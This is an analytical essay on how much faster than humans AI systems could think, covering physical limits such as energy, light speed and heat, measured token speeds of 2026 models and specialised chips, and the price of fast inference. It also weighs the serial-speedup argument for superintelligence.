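Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, are much more pessimistic. They start from a detailed simulation of 10 million neurons by the Swiss Blue Brain Project, which drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would draw 2.7 gigawatts and still run about 30,000 times slower than a living brain. On these figures, matching the speed of one human brain would take about 65 times the generating capacity of the United States. The calculation assumes that equal intelligence requires as much computation as the brain's biology carries out. Language models write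 essays and computer programs without simulating the chemistry of neurons, which is evidence against the assumption, at least for those tasks. The estimate is more relevant to whole brain emulation, if that turns out to need so much detail.

Builders also can't count on making hardware a million times more efficient than the brain. Cannell estimates that such a machine would have about one electronvolt to spend on each synaptic operation, which is less than ordinary reliable circuits need. Computers use much of their energy to move data. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two numbers on a chip may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. Brains have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* cites a finding that communication uses 35 times more energy than computation in the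 human cortex.

Keeping every weight beside its own multiplier saves most of this traffic, but it makes the machine very large. In the discussion below his post, Erdil calculated that 10<sup>15</sup> multipliers, enough to match his estimate of the brain, would cover about two square kilometres at the H100's density. Light takes over three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The chip engineer had assumed that a brain ticks about a thousand times a second, which would leave a speedup of 300. The engineer answered that designers would divide the machine into thousands of chips with their own clocks, linked by optical fibres. Erdil doubted that this would help with latency, because a signal would still take as long to cross the machine.

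The general rule is that a machine loses its advantage in signal speed in proportion to its size. A nerve signal at 100 metres a second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.5 milliseconds. If a thought has to cross the machine as often as it crosses the brain, light speed sets these limits:

| Width of the machine | Time for light to cross | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 15 centimetres | 0.5 nanoseconds | 3,000,000 |
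| 4.5 metres | 15 nanoseconds | 100,000 |
| 100 metres | 0.33 microseconds | 4,500 |
| 1 kilometre | 3.3 microseconds | 450 |

Heat makes it hard to keep the machine small. At 100 watts per square centimetre, a 20-megawatt machine needs 20 square metres of chip. Laid out flat, that is a square about 4.5 metres wide. At that size, the speed of light limits the speedup to a factor of 100,000, short of the factor of a million that the 20 megawatts were meant to power. For a flat machine as efficient as a brain, the highest speedup within both limits is roughly 200,000. At the H100's efficiency, it is about 66,000. Stacking the chips would raise both figures, if the builders could get coolant between the layers. A design in which most signals travel only a short distance would also allow a higher speedup.

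These limits would allow a machine to think tens of thousands of times faster than a person, if thinking needs no more than about a thousand operations in series per spike and somebody pays for very specialised hardware. Even if it needed thirty times as many operations in series, the speedup would still be in the hundreds, enough to do a year's thinking in little more than a day. But transistor speed is almost useless for predicting the speed of the machines that companies actually run. Chips with transistors of much the same generation can produce anywhere from a few tens of tokens a second to many thousands, depending on the size of the model and where the chip stores its weights.

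## How fast current AI models think

A language model has to write its tokens one at a time. For each token, it runs through all its layers and, on ordinary chips, reads its weights again. This gives a probability for every possible next token, and the model picks one and adds it to the text it uses for the next step. In a model with 100 layers, 1,000 tokens of reasoning therefore take 100,000 layer calculations, which must run in order however much hardware is available.

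Models read much faster than they write because they have all the tokens of a document from the start and can process thousands of them in one pass. But models built for difficult problems usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so most of their thinking happens at writing speed.

Diffusion language models partly avoid this limit. They start with a passage of blanks, predict all the missing tokens at once, keep some of the predictions and repeat, so a sentence might take ten rounds. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded Google's Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second in May 2025. In June 2026 he got at least 500 from a newer model of the same type. Google compared Gemini Diffusion with one of its cheapest ordinary models, so diffusion models have not yet been shown to match the best serial models.

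### Ways to shorten the delay

One solution is to keep the weights next to the circuits that use them. Cerebras (2026) makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among its 900,000 cores. The memory delivers 21 petabytes a second, over 6,000 times as much as an H100's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras puts different layers on different wafers and passes each token's intermediate results from one wafer to the next. The system generates up to 750 tokens a second. Cerebras says the weights and numerical precision are the same as in OpenAI's standard service.

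Amazon announced a similar system in December 2026. It has 512 gigabytes of on-chip memory that delivers 41 petabytes a second (Hardwareluxx, *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, 2026). Amazon demonstrated it with its own model, Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights but uses only 55 billion per token, and which generates up to 2,200 tokens a second (EconoTimes, *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second*, 2026). At one byte per weight, the system could in theory read those 55 billion weights in 1.3 microseconds, but each token takes about 455 microseconds at Ergo's top speed. The comparison is rough, because a machine that spreads the layers over many chips uses only part of its bandwidth at any moment. Even so, the gap is so large that much of the remaining delay probably comes from working through the layers and sending results between chips.

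A small model can also help a large one, in a technique that engineers call speculative decoding. The small model quickly guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This takes little longer than producing a single token, because the large model reads its weights only once. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If the small model makes *k* guesses and each has a probability *p* of being accepted, one pass of the large model produces on average

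(1 − *p*<sup>*k*+1</sup>) / (1 − *p*) tokens.

With four guesses and an 80% chance of accepting each, a model produces an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass. Even with unlimited guesses, the average could not exceed five. The gain is likely to be smallest in the hardest passages, where a small model guesses badly.

The chip from the Canadian company Taalas runs the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with the weights built into the circuit. Taalas measured 17,000 tokens a second in its own laboratory, or 59 microseconds per token. The model has 32 layers, so each takes less than two microseconds. In CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator delivers up to 17,000 tokens/s* (2026), a reviewer who tried the public demonstration got 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second on typical questions. When he asked for a 100-page book about the meaning of life, he received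 an outline of 14 chapters in 0.064 seconds.

The drawback is that each chip can run only one model. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* explains that Taalas can switch to a new model by changing two metal layers of the design, but chips that have already been made can't be switched.

The simplest way to reduce the delay is to use a smaller model, which has fewer weights to read and often fewer layers. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Spark also runs on Cerebras's wafers.

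### Measured speeds

Most published speeds come from companies that sell the chips or the models, but VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) describes a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In that test, Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 23 times faster than the median provider, which would put the median at about 43 tokens a second.

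The leading closed models normally run at similar speeds. *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (Edwards, 2026) gives 68.2 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes 750 tokens a second as up to 14 times the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

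Ordinary graphics processors can also run much faster than this when operators configure them for speed. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reports that Xiaomi and a partner ran a trillion-parameter model at 1,000 tokens per second on one standard server with eight GPUs. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that a single session on an Nvidia rack ran 42% faster than it had on the same rack about a month earlier.

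| Model and hardware | Parameters | Date | Tokens a second | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard service | Not published | August 2026 | About 54 | OpenAI (implied) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard service | Not published | February 2026 | 68 | Edwards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras | Not published | August 2026 | Up to 750 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on an Nvidia rack | Not given | November 2026 | 848 | EconoTimes |
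| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 1 trillion | May 2026 | 981 | VentureBeat |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro on eight GPUs | 1 trillion | June 2026 | Over 1,000 | Gizchina |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras | Not published | February 2026 | Over 1,200 | Willison |
| Ergo on Amazon's new system | 1.1 trillion | December 2026 | Up to 2,200 | Hardwareluxx |
| Llama 3.1 on Taalas's chip | 8 billion | February 2026 | Over 17,000 | Taalas |

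The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024, but their standard speed has hardly changed. Cerebras announced that it had run the largest Llama 3.1 at 969 tokens a second, which it said was 12 times the speed of GPT-4o and 18 times that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those two models, among the best of 2024, therefore ran at about 81 and 54 tokens a second. Developers seem to have used improvements in hardware and software mostly for better models and cheaper service.

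The same models now run much faster than they used to. In August 2024, Willison noted that Cerebras was running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 1,800 tokens a second. Eighteen months later, Taalas ran the same model more than nine times faster, although it also stored the weights less precisely.

### Converting tokens to human speed

Calculating a speedup factor from these figures requires an estimate of how many tokens a second a person thinks, and there is no agreed number. Someone typing 40 words a minute produces about 0.9 tokens a second. Ordinary speech, at 150 words a minute, is 3.3 tokens a second, and reading at 240 words a minute is 5.3. Ten tokens a second would be 450 words a minute, which is faster than most people read, so it is a generous estimate for human thought.

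*Ultra Instinct*, a blog post by the leader of a team at the robot company 1X, gets a figure of one token a second from an estimate that people consciously perceive only 10 bits of information a second. A token carries 10 bits if it is chosen from 1,024 equally likely options, but tokens in real text are much easier to predict. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a typical token carries perhaps four or five bits, and 10 bits a second would be two tokens a second or slightly more. The estimate also covers only conscious perception, and a person may do a lot of thinking that never reaches consciousness.

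The choice between one and ten tokens a second changes every speedup by a factor of ten:

| Model's speed (tokens a second) | Speedup if people think at 1 token a second | Time for a year of thought | Speedup if people think at 10 | Time for a year of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 54 | 6.8 days | 5.4 | 68 days |
| 750 | 750 | 12 hours | 75 | 4.9 days |
| 2,200 | 2,200 | 4 hours | 220 | 1.7 days |
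| 17,000 | 17,000 | 31 minutes | 1,700 | 5.2 hours |

If tokens are a fair measure of thought, the fastest large models of late 2026 were at or near the speed needed to do a year's thinking in a day. The standard services were much too slow for this on either assumption.

A millionfold speedup, the figure in the classic statements of the argument, would require one to ten million tokens a second, 59 to 590 times the speed of Taalas's chip. Llama has 32 layers, so the chip would have 3 to 31 nanoseconds for each layer, or 3 to 31 clock cycles at a billion cycles a second. Each layer adds up thousands of products at several successive stages, and adding 4,096 numbers in pairs takes twelve rounds. Even the lower target would therefore probably need a faster clock or a model with fewer layers.

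A token is also a poor unit of thought. A model may write two pages of reasoning about something a person sees at a glance, and some models use more tokens than others on the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model got stronger results than earlier ones on several evaluations while producing substantially fewer tokens. At the same token speed, a model that needs half as many tokens finishes in half the time, but tokens per second doesn't measure that difference.

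Models also take time to produce their first token. *Ultra Instinct* puts this delay at about half a second for a modern model, which makes the model slower to react than a person in conversation. The delay hardly matters for an hour of uninterrupted reasoning, but it adds up over thousands of short exchanges with other software.

### Elapsed time on whole tasks

Another approach is to give the same job to a model and a skilled person and time them both. This avoids converting tokens into thoughts, but it makes sense only for jobs that both can do. In the comments on Erdil's post on clock speeds, one participant made the same point and estimated that the language models of 2024 were ten to a hundred times faster than people at such jobs.

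Generating tokens faster does not speed up the whole job by the same amount. Cerebras compared GPT-5.6 Sol on its own hardware with the same model on OpenAI's standard service. The Cerebras version finished a sample of professional tasks, such as work on legal, financial and engineering documents, 5.6 times faster, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, 6.9 times faster.

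If the tokens came 14 times faster in these tests, Amdahl's law implies that producing them had taken about 88% of the original time on the professional tasks. The other 12% would have been spent on steps that the new hardware did not speed up, such as running other programs. Even a model that produced tokens instantly would then be less than nine times as fast as the standard version on these tasks. For the exam questions, which involve fewer steps of this kind, the limit would be about 12.6 times as fast.

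Comparisons with people are rarer, and the companies that benefit from the results publish most of them. OpenAI says that its models helped the chip maker AMD achieve roughly a year of progress on a graphics chip in less than five months, a speedup of at least 2.4. Those months presumably include work by AMD's own engineers. According to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, Amazon claims that its agents took about a week to do chip-design work that had taken engineers months, and produced a circuit nearly 30% more energy-efficient. If "months" means three, the speedup was about 13. But the agents ran hundreds of experiments at the same time, so the result does not show how fast any one of them thought.

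The same problem affects the much larger port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported in July 2026 that AI agents had ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 50 workflows running in parallel. That is almost 49,000 lines a day, but fewer than 1,000 a day for each workflow. If all fifty ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 550 days.

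If a good programmer could port and test 500 lines per working day, the whole program would take about 1,070 working days, or a little over four years. The agents finished roughly 140 times sooner. Dividing that speedup among the fifty workflows makes each one less than three times as fast as the programmer. If the programmer managed only 100 lines a day, each workflow would be about 14 times as fast. These figures probably underestimate the serial speedup, because a single workflow would not have had to fit its changes together with those of 49 others. Even so, most of the port's speed came from parallel work.

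Each workflow finished about 40 lines an hour. At roughly ten tokens a line, Claude Opus 4.6 could write 40 lines in six seconds at its standard speed. The workflows must have spent nearly all their time on other work, such as reading the old code, reasoning about it, running tests and correcting mistakes. Writing the final code instantly would have saved almost no time, although faster reasoning could have saved a lot.

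A port also suits AI agents unusually well because the old program specifies what the new one has to do, tests can catch many of the mistakes, and different agents can work on different files. Few research projects have all three advantages.

### Speed against quality

The fastest models are usually not the best ones. Taalas's chip runs a small model from 2024, and CNX Software's reviewer warns that its answers are not always correct. When Willison asked GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, it answered much faster than the full GPT-5.3-Codex but drew an orange duck whose body had merged with the bicycle. In the full model's drawing, both the pelican and the bicycle were recognisable. One comparison is weak evidence, but the difference is what one would expect from a smaller model.

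Erdil thinks this trade-off is a reason not to measure thinking speed in tokens at all. A model that produced random tokens could be extremely fast by that measure. GPT-4 took longer per token than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but he thinks it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any task that requires real thought.

However, the trade-off between speed and quality applies mainly within a given kind of hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14 times faster on Cerebras's wafers with the same weights, so users pay more but get the same quality. Ergo likewise runs about five times faster on Amazon's new chips. Better hardware can therefore speed up a good model without making it worse, at least by these amounts.

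The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025) that far larger speedups are possible. He starts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that ran on Cerebras hardware at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. He would not be surprised if a combination of improvements cut that time to about 10 milliseconds, which would be about 150 times faster.

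Some of his proposals would shorten the time each token takes. Engineers could raise the clock speed and cool the chips more aggressively, merge several layers into one wide layer, or build the weights into the circuit, as Taalas has since done with a smaller model. Eventually they could train a network as a single mass of logic gates with no separate layers, so that signals took the shortest possible route through it. Other proposals would reduce the number of tokens. A model could leave out unnecessary parts of its written reasoning, or write in a programming language with a huge library of ready-made functions, so that a whole program took only a few tokens.

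A good part of Gwern's factor of 150 comes from writing fewer tokens, and it is unclear how far that would work outside programming. A short command can call up a sorting routine because somebody has already written one, but a model searching for a new proof can't call up steps that nobody has found. If the whole factor came from producing tokens faster, the model would produce 225,000 a second. That is 22,500 times human speed even if people think at ten tokens a second, and it would support the ten-thousandfold speedup that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

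Several of the other steps, such as removing parts of the network or training a smaller one to imitate it, also risk making the model worse. To make up for this, Gwern suggests running ten fast copies and picking the best result, which he thinks could match a model about ten times larger. This works well if checking an answer is quick and reliable, as it often is for a program with good tests. In research, finding out which of ten ideas is right may take longer than coming up with them.

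Gwern also argues that speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. A robot hand with a fast enough camera wins every game of rock-paper-scissors because it sees the opponent's move in time to beat it. A share trader who is a nanosecond faster than the others may win most of the trades. These examples show that a fast system can be dangerous or profitable without being clever, but success in both depends mostly on reacting first, and a scientist gains much less from being first with a wrong answer.

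AI may also be slowest where speed would be most valuable. The participant who estimated a speedup of ten to a hundred pointed out that old chess programs were slower than good human players. If future models must search a great many possibilities to match an expert, they might likewise be much faster than people at easy tasks but slower at sufficiently difficult ones.

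## What fast thinking costs

Fast tokens cost more than slow ones because they need more hardware. When OpenAI introduced Ultrafast, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras's wafers, it offered the service only to selected customers and promised to widen access as capacity grew. The speed premise requires the cost to be bearable, and enough prices have now been published to check this roughly.

### Why companies serve many users at once

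An ordinary chip reads a model's weights from memory for every new token, but it can apply each set of weights it loads to the next token of every conversation it is handling. Engineers call this batching, and the number of conversations is the batch size.

Erdil begins his model of what it costs to run language models with the case of a single chip. Here the time per token is the larger of two quantities:

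- size of the weights / memory bandwidth
- arithmetic per token × batch size / the chip's arithmetic speed.

Serving more users at once adds arithmetic, but the chip still reads the weights only once per step. Suppose that an H100, rented at $2 an hour, runs a model with 8 billion two-byte weights. Reading the weights takes about 4.8 milliseconds, so a single user gets about 200 tokens a second and pays $2.70 per million tokens. In the same 4.8 milliseconds, the chip can do the arithmetic for about 300 users. If 300 people share it, each still gets 200 tokens a second, and the cost falls below one cent per million tokens. Beyond 300, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, so adding users slows everyone down without lowering the cost per token.

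In this simple case, cheap tokens are just as fast as expensive ones. In practice, speed and price conflict because some of the work grows with each extra user. For example, the chips that share a large model have to exchange intermediate results for every conversation in the batch. The results for a smaller batch take less time to send, but fewer users share the cost of the weights.

The savings from batching are therefore smaller in practice than in the single-chip case. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, compared with a factor of six under perfect sharing. The test also missed the steepest part of the fall in cost, because it started with eight requests already sharing the machine.

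Batching helps least with long conversations. For every token it writes, a model also has to read its stored record of the text so far, and each conversation has its own record. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion weights. After 100,000 tokens of text, it has to read 36 gigabytes of this record for each new token. If more than about seven conversations of that length share a machine, reading the records takes longer than reading the weights. Erdil estimates that reading them costs 6.06 dollars per million output tokens, and adding users does not reduce this cost. DeepSeek-V3 stores its record in about a sixth of the space, so better design can remove much of the cost. But a mind that spends months of subjective time on one problem would presumably need a long record.

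### How steeply the price rises

Messages between chips take time, so extra speed gets more and more expensive, up to a point where no amount of money makes the model faster. Erdil cites an argument by Jacob Steinhardt that if messages took no time, each doubling of the cost per token could quadruple the speed. A company would use eight times as many chips at half the efficiency, and each token would take a quarter of the time.

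Erdil calculates two settings for several models on H100s. One is a good bargain for customers who value speed highly, and the other is the fastest possible. He gives no price for the fastest setting, but it follows from the number of chips, the speed and the rent of two dollars an hour:

| Model | Speed at the efficient setting (tokens a second) | Cost per million tokens | Top speed (tokens a second) | Implied cost per million tokens |
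|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 0.27 dollars | 189 | 71 dollars |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 1.31 dollars | 122 | 219 dollars |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 1.10 dollars | 215 | 36 dollars |

For the largest Llama, doubling the speed multiplies the cost per token by about 170. This is an extreme case, because the fastest setting gives one conversation an entire 48-chip machine. A company willing to give up a little speed could serve several more users on the same machine and split the cost among them. Still, none of the three models can much more than double its speed on these chips, at any price.

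Erdil also estimates how much customers care about speed. He assumes that a token's value grows as a power of the speed at which it arrives, and finds that a power of about three fits 2024 prices and speeds. A token that arrives twice as fast would then be worth eight times as much. That may be right for somebody waiting at a screen, but it can't be right for all work. If it were, a service 2.5 times faster would be worth almost 16 times as much, and hardly anyone would have chosen the standard service given the 2026 surcharges for faster service.

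### What developers charge for speed

Several developers sell the same model at more than one speed. Willison noted two early examples. In August 2025, Moonshot offered a version of Kimi K2 that ran four times faster, for twice the price in the first month and four times the price after that. In February 2026, Anthropic began selling a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster for six times the price.

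By June, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed the same speedup for Claude Opus 4.8 at 50 dollars per million output tokens. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) lists the standard price as 25 dollars, so the fast price had fallen from six times the standard price to twice in about four months. The drop might reflect better engineering, more spare chips or a smaller profit, and the price list doesn't show which.

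In its programming tool Codex, OpenAI charges in credits. OpenAI's *Speed* gives the rates for two models, both of which run 1.5 times faster in fast mode. Its Ultrafast service is a much better bargain:

| Service | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | 2.5 times | 6 times |
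| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | Up to 2.5 times | 2 times |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 4 times | 2 times, later 4 |
| OpenAI's Ultrafast | Up to 14 times | 6 times |

The last row combines the speed OpenAI announced for GPT-5.6 Sol with the price of GPT-6 Astra, a later and more expensive model. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the Ultrafast price of the newer GPT-6.2 models at three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. The planned doubling looks more like the end of an introductory offer than a change in the cost of running the chips, so prices are only a rough guide to costs.

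These services have had little independent testing. The software company WorkOS compared OpenAI's priority service, since renamed Fast mode, with the standard one. Over four runs of each, the priority service was 1.47 times as fast and cost about 1.9 times as much per run. Codex's own fast mode cost nearly three times as much per run but took about as long as OpenAI's standard service for programmers, because standard Codex was slower to begin with.

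### The price of a working year

A person who thinks at ten tokens a second produces 72 million tokens in a working year of 2,000 hours. A model would have to write 833 tokens a second to produce as many in 24 hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a standard price of 20 dollars per million output tokens, so the year's output would cost 1,440 dollars. The standard service would take about 15 days to write it, and Ultrafast would take a little under 27 hours.

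Ten tokens a second is only a guess, so the estimate is worth repeating at a tenth and at ten times that rate:

| Human thinking speed (tokens a second) | Tokens in a working year | Speed needed to finish in 24 hours (tokens a second) | Output cost at 20 dollars per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 million | 83 | 144 dollars |
| 10 | 72 million | 833 | 1,440 dollars |
| 100 | 720 million | 8,333 | 14,400 dollars |

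Almost any fast service would be enough for the first row. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, for example, promises large customers more than 80 tokens a second from GPT-5.6 Sol. No large model of 2026 is fast enough for the last row. Even Amazon's Ergo, at its top speed of 2,200 tokens a second, would need almost four days.

These costs are for the standard service, which is too slow for the last two rows. The surcharge for speed is easiest to see with GPT-6 Astra, since its standard price is public and OpenAI sells it at a discount as well as at a premium. At ten tokens a second, a working year of its output costs:

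| Service | Dollars per million output tokens | Dollars per working year |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, for work that can wait | 25 | 1,800 |
| Standard | 50 | 3,600 |
| Fast | 100 | 7,200 |
| Ultrafast | 300 | 21,600 |

If a researcher costs an employer 150,000 dollars a year, even the Ultrafast year is cheap by comparison. But if people think at 100 tokens a second, the same year would cost 216,000 dollars, more than the researcher.

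A model that does research has to stop often to run a program or look something up, and each time it continues, the customer pays for it to reread the conversation as well as for its new output. Companies charge much less for rereading text kept in storage since the last reading. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 rereads stored text for 50 cents per million tokens, a tenth of the price of new input. Suppose it stops after every 1,000 tokens of output and has 100,000 tokens to reread each time. Over 72 million tokens of output, it would stop 72,000 times and reread 7.2 billion tokens, for $3,600. The output itself would cost $1,800, so rereading would be two thirds of the total. Without the storage discount, rereading would cost $36,000.

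A model that generates as many tokens as a person does in a working year won't necessarily produce work of the same quality. It might fill 72 million tokens with good research, or start repeating itself after the first hundred thousand. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes a better measure, the expected cost of getting one correct solution, and compares it with the approximate cost of hiring an expert. If a 1,440-dollar attempt has a one in ten chance of success, a correct solution costs 14,400 dollars on average, plus the cost of recognising it. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, no budget is large enough. The paper found that models that reason at length were the cheapest by this measure for complex quantitative problems, despite costing more per token.

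### How quickly the price falls

Every estimate shows the price of a fixed level of ability falling quickly, but the estimated rates differ widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The median fall in Epoch's analysis was 50-fold per year, with large differences between tests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined Epoch's data with prices from Artificial Analysis and found a fall of only about 5- to 10-fold per year. *Cost-of-Pass* found that the cost of solving complex quantitative problems had roughly halved every few months. Halving every four months would be an eightfold fall per year, which is closer to the lower estimate.

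The assumed rate of price decline makes a difference of a year or two. Suppose the first machine able to do a researcher's job costs 100 times too much to use widely. If the price fell 50-fold each year, it would be low enough in 14 months. It would take two years at 10-fold a year and almost three at 5-fold.

These rates describe abilities that models already have. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much recent progress on difficult tests has come from using more expensive models, so the best available performance can become more expensive while any given level of performance gets cheaper. The first human-level system would be the best available model when it appeared, so its early users would pay the price of the best available performance.

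The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running models will be a lasting burden on AI progress. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later use, but it pays for inference each time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that the cost recurs, but replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls so fast that the burden at that level may not last. Both positions can hold if the frontier keeps moving, with each new ability expensive at first and cheap a few years later, while the newest ones are always expensive. Cost would then probably delay the speedup the argument predicts by a few years rather than prevent it. But the argument is often used to predict what would happen in the first weeks, when falling prices would hardly help.

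Cheaper tokens are also not necessarily faster. In the online discussion *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a contributor to the price research agrees that many companies' prices are for services tuned partly for speed, but hopes that using each model's cheapest provider limits the problem. If it does, the resulting price trend mostly reflects slow, cheap tokens.

Erdil's model suggests that on ordinary graphics processors, speed rises much more slowly than prices fall. Each new generation of Nvidia's chips raises the speed at a fixed cost per token by only about 25%, so three generations would roughly double it. Shrinking the AI models helps more, because Erdil finds that speed varies with the inverse square root of a model's size. If developers fit the same ability into a model a quarter as large, each token needs about a quarter of the arithmetic, but the model runs only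 twice as fast. A tenfold fall in price from shrinking models would make them about three times as fast. Most of the benefit of falling prices would therefore go into running more AIs at once, unless developers moved to different hardware.

### One fast mind or many slow ones

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between running a model faster and running more copies of it. By Erdil's figures for the largest Llama, a laboratory with 48 H100s could run one copy at 122 tokens a second. If it divided the same chips into six groups of eight, it could run 348 copies at 61 tokens a second each. The copies would run at half the speed but produce 174 times as many tokens in total.

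Moderate speedups are less wasteful, and developers' prices roughly indicate how many standard-speed copies could run for the price of one fast copy. If a mode is *s* times as fast and costs *m* times as much per token, one copy in that mode costs as much per hour as *s* × *m* standard copies. Claude's fast mode, at 2.5 times the speed and twice the price per token, costs as much per hour as five standard copies. Ultrafast, at 14 times the speed and six times the price, costs as much as 84.

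Whether several standard copies or one fast copy would finish a project first depends on how much of the work the standard copies can share. By Amdahl's law, 84 standard copies would beat one Ultrafast copy if they could divide more than about 94% of the work evenly. Five standard copies would beat one copy in Claude's fast mode if they could divide more than 75%. The law leaves out the time the copies would spend reading each other's work, so in practice they would need to share more than this to win. A laboratory could also use a fast copy for the steps that have to happen in order and standard copies for everything else.

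Anthropic similarly recommends fast mode for live debugging and urgent deadlines, and standard mode for long autonomous tasks "where speed matters less". A long research project is one such task, and a customer who can leave ten of them running overnight has little reason to pay extra to speed up any one of them. A laboratory racing a competitor to a discovery might pay for the extra speed.

The first human-level system would probably run slowly for most of its users, for several reasons. It would probably be large, and by Erdil's rule a model with four times as many weights runs at half the speed. Its reasoning might be long and repetitive, because developers usually make a new ability work before they make it efficient. Demand would be high, so a company could earn more from its chips by running large batches than small ones. Specialised hardware might also arrive after the model, particularly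 chips with the weights built into the circuit, which nobody can design until the model is finished.

These are reasons to sell the system at an ordinary speed, and they apply less strongly to the developer's own use. A laboratory that expected a large return from faster research could reserve a few machines for fast copies and sell the rest of its capacity. OpenAI already does this on a small scale. Some of its staff use Ultrafast for research, and the company reports, without giving measurements, that they used to run experiments overnight and review them in the morning but are moving towards several rounds in a working day. A company that spends billions on chips could afford some years of thought at 21,600 dollars each, or even at ten times that price. Cost is much more likely to limit how many very fast minds a laboratory runs than to prevent it from running one.

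### Drexler's dollar

Drexler imagined a machine that did a 2,920-hour year of engineering for a dollar's worth of electricity. At ten tokens a second, that year comes to 105 million tokens. These would cost about 2,100 dollars at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard price, but that price also has to cover chips, buildings, staff and profit.

Drexler's energy estimate looks surprisingly good. Eight H100s draw about 5.6 kilowatts, and at Erdil's efficient setting they produce roughly 3,500 tokens a second from the largest Llama, shared among 58 conversations. At that rate, an engineer's year of tokens would need about 46 kilowatt-hours, compared with 42 for Drexler's machine. The figure leaves out cooling and the other parts of the computer, and a Llama model from 2024 cannot replace an engineer. Still, the comparison suggests electricity is not the main obstacle to cheap machine thought. Renting the chips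 for the same work would cost about 138 dollars, 30 times as much as the electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

The big difference is time, since a single conversation at that setting would take about 20 days to produce the tokens that Drexler's machine would produce in ten seconds. Speed adds no cost in his example because he assumes that one mind can use the machine's full capacity and that the machine is so cheap to make that its cost hardly matters. Running the same Llama at its top speed on H100s would cut the 20 days to ten but raise the electricity used from 46 kilowatt-hours to about 8,000.

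## What a faster mind of the same quality gains

If a mathematician would prove a theorem after a year of uninterrupted thought, a copy of her running 365 times as fast would prove it in a day. The copy would have the same ideas in the same order. Even if the second half of the year was less productive than the first, the copy would get through those months faster too. A year of research that needs only thought would therefore take a day, almost by definition.

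The returns premise matters for the larger claims. Bostrom's million-times-faster emulation would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. But that is one mind's work, whereas billions of people contributed to the thousand years of history between the first universities and the space station. Nobody has seen one mind work for much more than seventy years, so nobody knows what it would still be producing in its second century. The emulation's value depends on how well extra time can replace extra people or better minds.

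### Speed, numbers and quality

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* also summarises Bostrom's view of how far his three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) can substitute for one another. They differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks a system can do by itself, but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually lead to the others. A fast mind could spend a subjective century working out how to design a better one, and a large enough organisation could design faster hardware.

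If Bostrom is right, a fast mind of ordinary quality could eventually do anything a better mind could, because it could build one. But the serial-speedup argument is that results would come in days. Designing and building a better mind first would be that quick only if it took very little besides thought.

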